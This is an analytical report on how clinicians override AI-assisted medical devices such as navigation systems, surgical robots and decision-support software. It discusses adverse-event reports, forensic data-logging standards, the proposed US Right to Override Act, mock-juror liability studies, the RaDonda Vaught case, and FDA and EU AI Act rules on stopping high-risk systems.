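When a hospital has no detailed recording, most of the public evidence about a device may come from adverse-event reports. In February 2026 Reuters published an investigation of such reports on medical devices that use AI. Tuoi Tre News (2026) reprinted it as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*.

Its main example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. TruDi doesn't move the instruments, so a surgeon overrides it by ignoring what it displays. Acclarent announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the system. The FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before that, and has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November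 2025, according to the reports. Most of these cases allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were.

This is about nine times as many reports a year as before, but it doesn't show that TruDi became more dangerous. If surgeons used it nine times as often after 2021, the rate of reports per operation would be the same, and the article doesn't include the number of operations. The FDA can also receive several reports about one incident and none about many others. The reports often lack detail, and the public versions omit trade secrets.

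Even if the risk did rise, the reports would not show that AI was responsible. According to Acclarent, the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. A navigation system can also display the wrong position because the scan is badly aligned with the patient's head or a tracking sensor has moved. A reader can't tell which of these caused the error from a report that records only that the displayed position was wrong.

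Two patients who had strokes after carotid artery injuries have sued in Texas, and both claim that the AI contributed. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on both. In one case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the artery. Reuters could not check this because a court order restricts access to the records.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and the alleged injuries.

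Integra is right about the limits of the reports, but those limits don't show that the device was safe. The injury reports are still a good reason to investigate, because so many of them describe the same kind of error. An investigator would want to know the position that TruDi displayed just before each injury, how well the scan was aligned, the software version and whether the AI features were on. The investigator could then compare the displayed position with the location of the injury on a later scan.

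The same difficulty affects other devices. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. About 115 of them (8%) mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The others may concern hardware or the patient's condition, or the people who filed them may not have known that software was involved.

At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data and some to "user confusion", but declined to explain fully what had happened in each. After an air crash, an independent investigator reads the flight recorder, whereas Medtronic investigated its own device and did not publish the details. Its conclusions may well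 be correct, but outsiders cannot check them.

Recalls are somewhat stronger evidence, since a company or the FDA has to conclude that a product needs correcting. Reuters cites a research letter that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that some AI devices reach the market with faults that better testing could have caught, although a recall may have nothing to do with the device's AI.

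### A standard for medical data recorders

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) has published a standard for a medical equivalent of the flight recorder, ANSI/AAMI 2700-2-1:2022, which covers forensic data logging. It applies to an "integrated clinical environment", in which devices from different manufacturers work together in the care of one patient.

The idea came partly from failures that one device's log might not explain. MD PnP, a research programme on connecting medical devices, documented a ventilator that failed in its laboratory when another system requested data for the patient's electronic record. The ventilator's log might show only the failure, and the other system's log only an ordinary request. An investigator would have to see both on one timeline to suspect a connection.

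*Medical Device Plug-and-Play Interoperability Standards and Technology Leadership* (Goldman and Whitehead, 2017), a report from the same programme, describes how the standard began. Goldman and Whitehead's team wrote a 36-page draft, and five device companies helped develop the proposal. AAMI's standards board asked for changes to two sections before approving the project in November 2016. Goldman and Whitehead argue that a synchronised log covering every manufacturer's devices is essential, partly because companies worry about liability when their products are connected to someone else's. A manufacturer has less reason to worry if it can prove that its pump followed a faulty command from another device.

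AAMI's standard *Medical devices and medical systems* (2022) sets requirements for how a logging system functions and performs, protects its data and works with other equipment. These requirements cover recording, storage and playback. The log should help investigators confirm whether the system and its components were operating as intended. The standard doesn't require the logging system to monitor the patient in real time, and it doesn't cover clinical management. Investigators would therefore still need the clinical record to judge whether an override was medically justified.

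Al-Faruque (2023) reported in *FDA recognizes three new international medical device software security standards* that the FDA has recognised the standard. A manufacturer may now cite it when applying to the FDA, to give reviewers confidence in its product. Citing the standard is voluntary, and a manufacturer can use another method instead. Recognition does not require hospitals to install a recorder. The standard might not cover a surgical robot that does not connect to other devices.

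Airlines have no such choice, because an airliner may not fly without its recorders. Medicine probably doesn't need a similar rule for every device. The case for requiring a log is stronger for devices that dose drugs or cut tissue by themselves, because a clinician may have to explain actions she didn't command. European law has some similar duties for AI systems, which a later section covers.

### A model record of one override

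In a hypothetical operation, a robot is cutting tissue beside an artery at 2 mm/s. It tracks the artery with a camera and recalculates its path as the tissue moves. Smoke from the cutting tool drifts across the camera's view, and the robot turns towards the artery. The surgeon presses the stop button, then switches to manual control and withdraws the instrument. The table shows what the device should record.

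| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | 3.2.1, installed nine days earlier | Did a recent update cause this, and which other hospitals use it? |
| Clocks | Robot, camera and cutting unit within 0.02 s of each other | Can we trust the order of events? |
| Mode | Automatic until 10:42:06.8, then stopped; manual from 10:42:11.0 | Who had control at each moment? |
| Robot's command | Follow a new path at 2 mm/s from 10:42:05.2 | What was the robot trying to do? |
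| Surgeon's command | Stop at 10:42:06.8; withdraw by hand from 10:42:11.0 | What did she ask for, and when? |
| Sensor values | Estimated distance from tip to artery: 4.6 mm at 10:42:05.0 and 7.6 mm at 10:42:05.1 | Did the robot have the anatomy right? |
| Alerts shown | "Tracking quality low" in small text at 10:42:05.3, with no sound | What warning did she get, and was she likely to notice it? |
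| Time to yield | Arm still after 0.2 s; cutting current off after 1.3 s | Did the machine respond fast enough? |
| Patient's state | No bleeding; mean blood pressure 78 mmHg before and after | Did the error or the override harm the patient? |
| Surgeon's reason | "Tip heading for artery, smoke in view", dictated at 10:44 | What did she see that made her intervene? |

The sensor values indicate that the smoke had disrupted the tracking. The estimated distance to the artery jumped by 3 mm in a tenth of a second, much faster than the tip was moving. As a result, the robot turned into space that it wrongly calculated to be clear.

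An investigator who had only the robot's final estimate could blame the surgeon. The tip moved 3.6 mm in total (1.8 s at 2 mm/s). By the robot's calculation, it stopped 4.0 mm from the artery, so the override would look unnecessary. But if the earlier estimate of 4.6 mm was right, the tip stopped just 1.0 mm away. The saved video and the surgeon's mention of smoke would both support her.

The times also show how close the override came to failing. At 2 mm/s, the tip would have covered the 4.6 mm in 2.3 s. The surgeon took 1.6 s to notice, decide and press the button, and the arm took another 0.2 s to stop, which left half a second. The manufacturer could make the robot pause whenever its estimate jumps like this and add a sound to the alert. These changes could do more than retraining the surgeon to react faster, which would be a poor response.

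Another fault is that the electrode stayed live for 1.1 s after the arm had stopped, heating tissue a millimetre from the artery. Nobody would know this if the device had recorded only one "stop" time instead of recording the arm and the cutting current separately. Connecting the stop button to the cutting unit would fix the fault.

The device can fill in most of these fields automatically, and nobody should be able to edit them afterwards. But the surgeon has to supply her reason for the override, and her memory of it may change once she learns how the operation turned out. A short voice note as soon as the patient is safe would be more reliable than a form at the end of the day. The record should include the time of the note, so that an investigator can see whether she gave her reason before or after any complication appeared.

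The device should record throughout the operation and protect the minutes around each override from being overwritten. If it started recording only when the surgeon pressed the button, it would miss the jump in the tracking 1.7 s earlier. It would also record nothing in an operation where she should have pressed the button but didn't. To catch some of those cases, the device could also protect the recording whenever its tracking estimate jumps or the tip comes within 2 mm of a major vessel, even if no one intervenes.

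## The Right to Override Act and the use of override records

A surgeon's note that smoke interfered with a robot's camera could help the manufacturer fix the robot. Her employer could also consider the note when deciding whether to keep her on, and a patient's lawyer could read it out in court. The *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997), a 2025 US Senate bill, would stop employers from punishing clinicians for overriding decision-support software but would still let lawyers use records of those overrides.

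Senator Edward Markey introduced the bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal on 9 October 2025. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) lists three sponsors, all Democrats, and shows that the bill was still with the Senate's health committee at the end of August 2026, so its protections were not yet in force.

### What employers would have to do

The bill covers technology that uses algorithms or models to support decisions and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". This includes machine learning and simple rules based on clinical guidelines, whether or not the FDA regulates the software as a medical device. Overriding the software means "making a decision contrary to" its output.

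Hospitals, health insurers and other employers of health professionals would need a policy that lets a professional override the software's output "in a timely manner" whenever the professional judges at the time that an override is right for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Employers would have to tell staff about the software and train them to use it. The training would have to cover when and how to override it, how its developers built it, and where it might be limited or biased.

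Each employer would also need a committee that met at least quarterly, had at least as many non-managers as managers, and included a place for any union representing the staff. Staff could report outputs they often had to override. If nurses were rejecting nine in ten of a system's alerts, for example, the committee could ask whether the system was useful.

An employer could not dismiss, demote or discipline a clinician for a permitted override, or give her a worse schedule or a bad performance review because of it. The protection depends on her judgement at the time, so it should still apply if the override turns out to be a mistake.

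An employer could claim that it dismissed an employee for a reason other than the override. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the burden of proof from the law that protects airline whistleblowers. The employee has to show that the override contributed to the dismissal, and the employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

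| What the employer did | Who could act | Possible cost to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to provide the policy, training or committee | Department of Health and Human Services | Civil penalties, under the same procedure as for breaches of health privacy law |
| Punished a clinician for an override | Department of Labor | Up to $76,987, or $769,870 for a repeat violation |
| Punished a clinician for an override | The clinician, in court | Up to three times her losses, plus $5,000 to $20,000 |
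| Retaliated against someone who complained or gave evidence | That person, in court | Up to three times the losses, plus $10,000 to $100,000 |

The Department of Labor could also fine an employer for retaliating against someone who complained, and state attorneys general could sue over any violation. But a clinician whose hospital gave her no way to override could not sue under the bill and would have to complain to the Department of Health and Human Services.

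Three unions with members in healthcare endorsed the bill: National Nurses United, the American Federation of Teachers and the Communications Workers of America. In *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2025), the president of National Nurses United accuses healthcare companies of using AI to replace nurses' judgement while cutting staff. The teachers' union accepts that AI can reduce paperwork, but says it cannot make up for staff shortages. The announcement gives no figures for its claim that clinicians often cannot override AI or can face sanctions for doing so. Hospitals and insurers would bear the cost of complying with the bill, which would place no direct duties on software developers.

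### Whether the bill covers a robot that is already moving

The bill probably covers a surgical robot's plan. When the kidney robot displays a cutting path and waits for approval, its software is making a recommendation, and a surgeon who rejects the path is making a decision contrary to it.

The bill's wording fits less well once the robot is cutting, because the robot is then carrying out a decision, and the bill defines software that "supports decision-making". A lawyer for the surgeon could argue that the robot is constantly predicting where the tissue is, that an output can be a "decision", and that pressing the stop button is a decision contrary to that output. A court could accept either reading. If Congress wants to protect a surgeon who stops a moving robot, it should expand the definition to include devices that carry out treatment.

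Even if the bill did cover a moving robot, it might not ensure that a surgeon could stop the robot in time. It does not define "timely". An hour may be soon enough to reject a suggested diagnosis, but a surgeon may have less than a second to stop a tool near an artery. The bill also places the duty on the hospital, which can train the surgeon and put the stop button within reach but cannot make the robot's arm stop faster. The hospital could refuse to buy a robot that stops too slowly, if the manufacturer publishes the stopping time.

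The bill could also conflict with hard limits. When an infusion pump compares each dose with a limit based on clinical guidelines and refuses anything higher, this is arguably an evaluation by an algorithm, so a hospital that set a hard limit might be denying nurses their right to override. The bill makes no exception for doses that would be wrong for almost any patient, where a hard limit makes most sense. It also protects only professionals, so an iLet user would gain no right to override her own pump.

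### How mock jurors judge an override

Under the bill, a clinician could keep her job after an override and still lose a malpractice case over it, because the text explicitly leaves such claims open. A jury could decide that case. Few real cases have reached court, so researchers have given hypothetical ones to members of the public.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a survey about a doctor who treated ovarian cancer with an AI's advice on the chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard 900 mg or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less blame. The survey was completed by 2,060 US adults in March 2020,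 and the researchers analysed responses from 1,356 of them, having excluded the others mostly for failing comprehension checks.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table groups average ratings by the dose the patient received, which separates the effect of overriding the AI from the effect of the dose.

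| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI overridden | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints one of the German doctors' averages as 60.07, an obvious misprint for 6.07.)

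In 2020, participants rated the doctor 1.22 points lower when she overrode the AI, whichever dose she gave. They rated her 0.68 points lower when she gave the nonstandard dose, which was five times the usual one, whether or not the AI had recommended it. Participants therefore judged a doctor more harshly for disagreeing with the AI than for giving the larger dose.

By 2023 the penalty for overriding had fallen to 0.42 points among US adults, about a third of its earlier size. Attitudes to AI may have changed, but the question's wording also changed slightly. German doctors took off 0.76 points when the fictional doctor overrode the AI to give the nonstandard dose. They took off 0.24 when she overrode it to give the standard dose, a penalty that could be due to chance.

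Both papers present these results as good news, because fear of lawsuits need not stop doctors from following useful AI advice. The results also mean that a doctor who doubts the AI has a legal reason not to override it. But the scenarios included only decisions that led to harm. A doctor who is confident that an override will prevent an injury can reduce her chance of being sued in the first place by overriding.

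The penalty also appears in radiology. Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for a missed brain bleed:

| What participants learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
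|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and they heard how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Error rates probably help the defense because a jury otherwise sees only the override that went wrong. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans as possible bleeds and only 20 show one. If a radiologist overrules 81 flags, 80 of them correctly, the trial will be about the one patient whose bleed she dismissed. A record of how often the AI raises false alarms would let her show that overruling it was usually right.

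How a radiologist uses AI also affects how jurors see her. In a follow-up, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. According to the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. If she had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) sided with the patient.

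Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist who read the scan twice, even though she was wrong both times, because she seemed to have taken more care. A surgeon who records her own incision line before seeing the software's, to guard against automation bias, could get a similar legal benefit.

Unlike real jurors, the participants in these experiments read a short account and answered without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with others. The fictional doctors also had time to think. Jurors might be more forgiving of a surgeon who had one second to decide whether to stop a robot, or they might blame her for interfering with a machine they assumed was more accurate.

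### How surgeons, hospitals and developers share liability

An override can fail because of the surgeon, the hospital or the device. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), covers how the law might divide responsibility. Hashimoto and colleagues note that there are few court decisions to rely on, so much of their analysis extends existing law to new devices.

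In their account, the surgeon remains the final decision-maker. If she follows a recommendation that a reasonably careful surgeon would have recognised as wrong, a court can find her negligent. Courts have rarely let doctors blame faulty software or guidelines. She can also be found negligent for rejecting the AI's recommendation, because she still has to meet the standard of care, the level of skill expected of a competent surgeon in the same situation.

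A hospital can be liable if it buys an unsuitable system, skips updates or keeps using one that performs badly. A developer can be liable for a defective design, poor testing or a failure to warn users about known limits. However, developers may use their contracts with hospitals to disclaim liability or shift the cost of claims.

This division works best for advice that a surgeon has time to check. If a tool moves too fast for a reasonably careful surgeon to stop, as in the earlier example near an artery, it would be unfair to call her negligent for reacting too slowly. The claim should then be against the manufacturer that chose the speed, or against a hospital that put the stop button out of reach. She needs a log with accurate times to make that argument.

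Hashimoto and colleagues also propose formally certifying surgeons to use particular AI tools, which would include knowing when to override them. A surgeon who lacked certification and didn't tell the patient could be in breach of informed consent, even if her technique was sound. Certification would give surgeons a clear standard to meet, but it would be of little use unless the test included realistic device failures. Hashimoto and colleagues also want surgeons to explain to patients beforehand how the surgeon can check and overrule the AI.

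### RaDonda Vaught and the medication cabinet

A nurse's override became part of a criminal prosecution after a patient died at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee in December 2017. No AI was involved. The patient, 75-year-old Charlene Murphey, was recovering from a brain bleed and needed a scan. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor prescribed the sedative Versed.

The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, could not find Versed in Murphey's drug list on a computerised medication cabinet. She used the cabinet's override function, which gives access to drugs not prescribed for the patient, and took out vecuronium by mistake. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Vaught injected it and left Murphey to be scanned. KFF Health News reports that Murphey was brain-dead by the time staff discovered the error.

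Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. They argued that she had bypassed a safeguard by using the override and then ignored repeated warnings, including that vecuronium is a powder, whereas Versed is a liquid. According to Advisory Board (2022), a prosecutor told the court, "There were multiple chances for RaDonda Vaught to just pay attention." An expert for the state testified that she had violated the standard of care for nurses, Loller reported for the Associated Press.

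Vaught admitted the error, but her lawyer argued that she could not have been reckless if she believed she was giving the right drug. He called her a scapegoat for the hospital's problems and disputed that vecuronium had caused the death. Vaught had told the state nursing board that overrides were part of everyday work, and that nurses needed one even to fetch a bag of fluids. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility* reports that Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied this. But a former Vanderbilt nurse testified for the prosecution that delays at the cabinets affected all the hospital's nurses at the time.

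In March 2022 the jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of the lesser charge of criminally negligent homicide and of gross neglect. She lost her nursing licence but did not go to prison.

If nurses overrode the cabinets every day, Vaught's override is weak evidence that she was reckless. To judge it fairly, a jury would need to know how often other nurses on the unit used the function and why, which the hospital's override data could have shown. The prosecution had a stronger argument in what she did afterwards, because she had several chances to read the label before the injection.

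The American Nurses Association and the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which works to prevent drug errors, criticised the verdict. They feared that criminal charges for mistakes would make staff less willing to report them, leaving hospitals with less chance to fix the causes. The trial gave some support to this concern. Michigan Public (2022) reports that prosecutors played a recorded interview with law enforcement in which Vaught admitted the error and said she had "probably just killed a patient".

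According to EBSCO, Vaught had typed only two letters to find the drug, and both drug names begin with "ve". Omnicell, a cabinet manufacturer, added a five-letter search for overrides in 2020, although hospitals have to turn it on. Another manufacturer, BD, made five letters standard in 2022. Longer searches make nurses less likely to pick the wrong drug from a list, while still letting them get one quickly in an emergency. This is better than removing the override, which would leave a nurse without access to a drug when the patient's list was wrong or out of date.

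The Right to Override Act would probably have done little for Vaught, because she was overriding a cabinet's restriction on drug access rather than rejecting clinical advice. Even if the bill had covered the cabinet, its limits on sharing override data would not have applied in a criminal case.

### Who may see the records

Under the bill, an employer's policy must prohibit sharing override data about a particular clinician, or about a group so small that someone could identify its members. Override data includes any record of whether clinicians followed or departed from the software's output, so a log showing that a doctor accepted 400 suggestions in a row also counts.

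There are two exceptions. An employer may share the data to inform a patient, or the patient's representative, about a decision in her care. It may also share the data in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings that involve malpractice, negligence or a violation of any law.

The bill has no exception for safety investigations. An employer can still review how well the software performs, but the bill doesn't clearly allow it to send an identifiable record to the manufacturer or another hospital. Even without the surgeon's name, a record may identify her if she is the only person at her hospital who uses the robot. Read literally, the bill would let a lawyer in a negligence case see the record of the smoke incident, but might keep it from the engineers who could prevent another one. Aviation has nearly the opposite arrangement, in which accident investigators get the cockpit recording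 and the regulator cannot use it to punish the pilot.

The exception for legal proceedings could discourage overrides. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology experiments, on the pressure to agree with AI: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects patients to undergo unnecessary scans and follow-up tests as a result. Similarly, a surgeon might let a robot continue for another second to avoid having to explain why she stopped it.

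The exception seems more likely to affect what the surgeon writes down than whether she presses the button. Few surgeons will think about a lawsuit during an emergency, but afterwards they will have time to consider whether to mention their doubts. Leaving out the reason could work against her, because the device has already logged the stop and, as in the smoke example, its data alone may make the override look unnecessary. It is hard to say how often clinicians would leave out such details, because the juror experiments tested how people judge doctors, not how doctors respond.

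Injured patients have a strong case for access to override records. A patient under anaesthetic cannot describe what happened, and the hospital and manufacturer hold most of the evidence. Without the override log, she may be unable to show whether the robot failed to respond to a stop command or the surgeon never gave one. She could sue the wrong party or not sue at all. Withholding the log could also hurt a surgeon who acted correctly, because the surgeon would lose the best evidence that the machine was at fault.

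The bill permits an employer to share the data in these cases but doesn't give the patient a right to it, so she would still have to obtain it through the court or under other laws. The rule binds employers but not manufacturers, which may hold the only readable copy of a robot's log.

A fairer rule would treat the log differently from a voluntary safety report. Both sides in a lawsuit should have access to the device's log, the surgeon's entry in the clinical record and the software's known error rates. A report she makes to help prevent another accident could go to a confidential programme like the one NASA runs for pilots, with a limit on its use against her. The bill would also need to let hospitals send identifiable logs to safety investigators and manufacturers, provided the recipients used them only to find and fix faults.

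## US and EU device law on overriding

The Right to Override Act would bind hospitals and insurers, but the manufacturer decides how fast a surgical robot moves and what its stop button does, and device law governs those decisions. In the US, the FDA reviews a robot before it goes on sale and can set conditions on how a surgeon stops it. The EU's AI Act is more explicit and requires a way for people to override or stop high-risk AI systems. That requirement doesn't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and EU lawmakers may change it before then.

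A hypothetical surgical robot sews two ends of bowel together. Its software proposes a position for each stitch on the camera image, and the surgeon approves the plan. The robot then drives a curved needle through the tissue and pulls the thread tight while she watches. The manufacturer already sells an earlier version that only copies the surgeon's hand movements.

### How autonomy changes the route to the US market

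The FDA puts devices in Class I, II or III according to risk. The earlier version would probably be in Class II, where devices usually reach the market through 510(k) clearance. To get clearance, the manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

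The autonomous version does raise a different question, which is whether a surgeon can stop a needle she isn't moving herself. If the FDA finds no suitable predicate, the robot falls into Class III by default. The manufacturer can then ask the FDA to move it to Class II through the De Novo route, or apply for premarket approval (PMA), the most demanding route. Agler warns developers that a Class II device may need a PMA once they add autonomy, and advises them to talk to the FDA early.

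Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, in *Regulating Digital Surgery to Balance Safety and Innovation*, a draft on the website of the surgeons' society SAGES, give an example of each route:

| Route | When the suturing robot could use it | Surgical example |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | A similar autonomous robot is already on the market | Maestro, which moves the camera |
| De Novo | No predicate exists, but the FDA can write rules that control the risk | MIRA, a miniature robot for bowel surgery |
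| PMA | Such rules would not be enough, so the manufacturer has to prove safety and effectiveness | An imaging system that checks the edges of removed breast tissue for cancer (under review at the time of the draft) |

Guzman and colleagues say premarket approval (PMA) is rare for surgical tools that use AI. De Novo, the route AquaBeam used in 2017, therefore seems the most likely one for the suturing robot. In a De Novo decision, the FDA sets special controls, which are binding requirements for that type of device. Later manufacturers can use the new device as a predicate, but they must meet the same controls.

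This makes the review of the first suturing robot especially important. If the special controls included a maximum stopping time, every later robot of that type would have to meet it. Competitors would have less reason to build a faster stop if the controls only required training.

The training requirement for waterjet systems like AquaBeam still applied in June 2026, but a manufacturer could meet it with a jet that stops slowly. Agler's August 2026 presentation sets no override requirement for surgical robots and refers developers to guidance on particular technologies, such as closed-loop devices.

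Guzman and colleagues propose stricter rules for any technology that can start an irreversible action by itself. They would put it in a high-risk tier that requires a De Novo or PMA review and randomised trials. They argue that a surgeon has no time to cross-check and correct a wrong action during an operation. However, their examples for this tier include the robots MIRA and Versius, which both follow the surgeon's hand movements. A tier based on who moves the instrument would be more useful for deciding which robots need a tested override.

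Software updates can also weaken an override. The FDA can authorize a predetermined change control plan for an AI device, which lets the manufacturer make specified updates without a new submission. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will test them, and their benefits and risks. Suppose an update makes the suturing robot more accurate, so the manufacturer raises the needle's speed from 2 mm/s to 3 mm/s. A needle 3 mm from a blood vessel would then reach it in 1.0 s instead of 1.5 s, leaving the surgeon less time to press the stop button, even though the button itself hasn't changed. The plan should therefore require the manufacturer to test the override with surgeons again after any increase in speed.

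### Testing whether surgeons can stop the needle

The FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors testing defines a critical task as one that could cause serious harm if the user performs it wrongly or not at all. Stopping a misdirected needle meets this definition. The guidance recommends testing critical tasks under realistic conditions, with at least 15 people from each user group.

In a convincing test, each surgeon would supervise the robot on a bowel model long enough to get used to it working well. Then, without warning, the needle would move toward a vessel 3 mm away at 2 mm/s. If the robot takes 0.2 s to stop, the surgeon has 1.3 s to notice, decide and press the button. The manufacturer should report how many surgeons pressed it in time, because the average could be 1.1 s even if several surgeons took 1.6 s, too long to keep the needle from hitting the vessel.

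The test should continue after the surgeon presses the button. Even if she stops the needle in time, she still has to free it from the tissue and finish the stitch by hand, which may be harder than pressing the button.

As with the eight pig gallbladders, a perfect result would not rule out a high failure rate. If the true rate were 18%, all 15 surgeons would still succeed about 5% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.18)^{15} \approx 0.05$$

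The manufacturer would need 59 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence. A test with 15 surgeons is better for finding causes of failure, such as a button hidden under a sterile drape, than for measuring the failure rate. The manufacturer would need a larger study, or a robot slow enough to leave the surgeon ample time to override it, before relying on the surgeon as the main protection.

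### What the FDA leaves to the surgeon

The FDA regulates devices but not medical practice. Federal law prevents it from limiting a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. States license and discipline doctors. The FDA can therefore require a stop button and training in its use, but it can't tell a surgeon when to press the button or punish her for pressing it unnecessarily.

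This division makes sense because the surgeon can examine the patient and the FDA can't. But it also means she may use the robot for something the manufacturer never tested. If she uses a bowel-suturing robot on an artery, a misplaced stitch could cause heavy bleeding within seconds. Tests on bowel would provide little evidence of whether she could intervene in time.

### Decision support that is not a device

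Some software that advises clinicians is outside the FDA's control altogether. Congress excluded it from the definition of a device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Agler lists four criteria, and the software has to meet all of them:

- It doesn't acquire or process medical images or signals from the patient's body.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
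- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

The suturing robot does not qualify because it acts instead of only recommending. Its planning software would not qualify even if the manufacturer sold it separately, because it processes camera images. A program might qualify if it read a patient's record, recommended a slower-dissolving thread because she takes steroids, and showed the surgeon the relevant entries and the guideline it used.

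The fourth criterion works best for advice of this kind, which a surgeon can check before the operation. Agler gives time-critical output as an example that fails the test. A surgeon can't review the reasoning behind a warning that she has a second to act on. But the experiments on automation bias show that clinicians can miss errors in advice even when they have the chance to check it. Software outside the FDA's control may therefore still need safeguards, and S. 2997 would give clinicians a right to override it.

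### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its requirements on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if EU device law requires an independent body to assess the device. The title of Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* indicates that the law firm expects AI-enabled devices to fall into this category.

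The suturing robot's manufacturer might dispute this by citing a 2026 amendment to the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that software used solely for automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. An argument that the robot's software only automates stitching would probably fail, because the software controls a needle inside a patient. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, another law firm's analysis, a system can also be high-risk because of the ways it could realistically fail, whatever its stated purpose.

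The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The table lists what those people must be able to do and one way the suturing robot might allow each.

| What Article 14 requires people to be able to do | Possible feature of the suturing robot |
|---|---|
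| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | A display of the needle's next path, and a warning when tissue is too swollen for reliable stitching |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training sessions with planted errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | Different colours for planned and finished stitches |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A way to reject a planned stitch, and room to remove a finished one |
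| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state" | A stop that also releases tension on the thread |

The requirement for a safe state is the most useful part for a surgical robot. If the arm freezes while pulling the thread tight, the thread can cut through the bowel wall as the patient breathes. To stop safely, the robot might have to loosen the thread before holding the arm still. If the needle is halfway through the tissue, the robot should also keep its grip until the surgeon has taken hold of the needle with another instrument.

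Article 14 leaves a lot to the manufacturer's judgement. It requires the abilities in the table only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it sets no maximum stopping time. Some outputs also cannot be fully reversed in practice; for example, removing a surgical stitch leaves the holes it made.

Article 14 also doesn't seem to give the surgeon a right to make the robot do whatever she wants. It would probably allow the robot to reject a stitch she drew outside its safety boundary, provided she could stop the robot and make the stitch by hand. A hard limit on the robot's actions is therefore easier to reconcile with Article 14 than a feature that prevents her from stopping the robot.

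### Standards for the stop button

Manufacturers rely on technical standards for more detailed requirements. IEC 80601-2-77 (2019) is the international standard for the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) cites its definition of a robotic surgical instrument as an invasive device that such equipment manipulates to perform surgery. The definition applies whether the surgeon or the software commands the movement, so it would cover the needle holder on both versions of the suturing robot.

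IEC 80601-2-77 supplements IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment, and manufacturers have to read the two together. Under the general standard, an emergency stop for moving parts should work with a single action and must not create a further hazard. A button that froze the suturing robot with its thread tight would arguably create one. After an emergency stop, the equipment has to stay disabled until someone takes a different, deliberate action to restart it.

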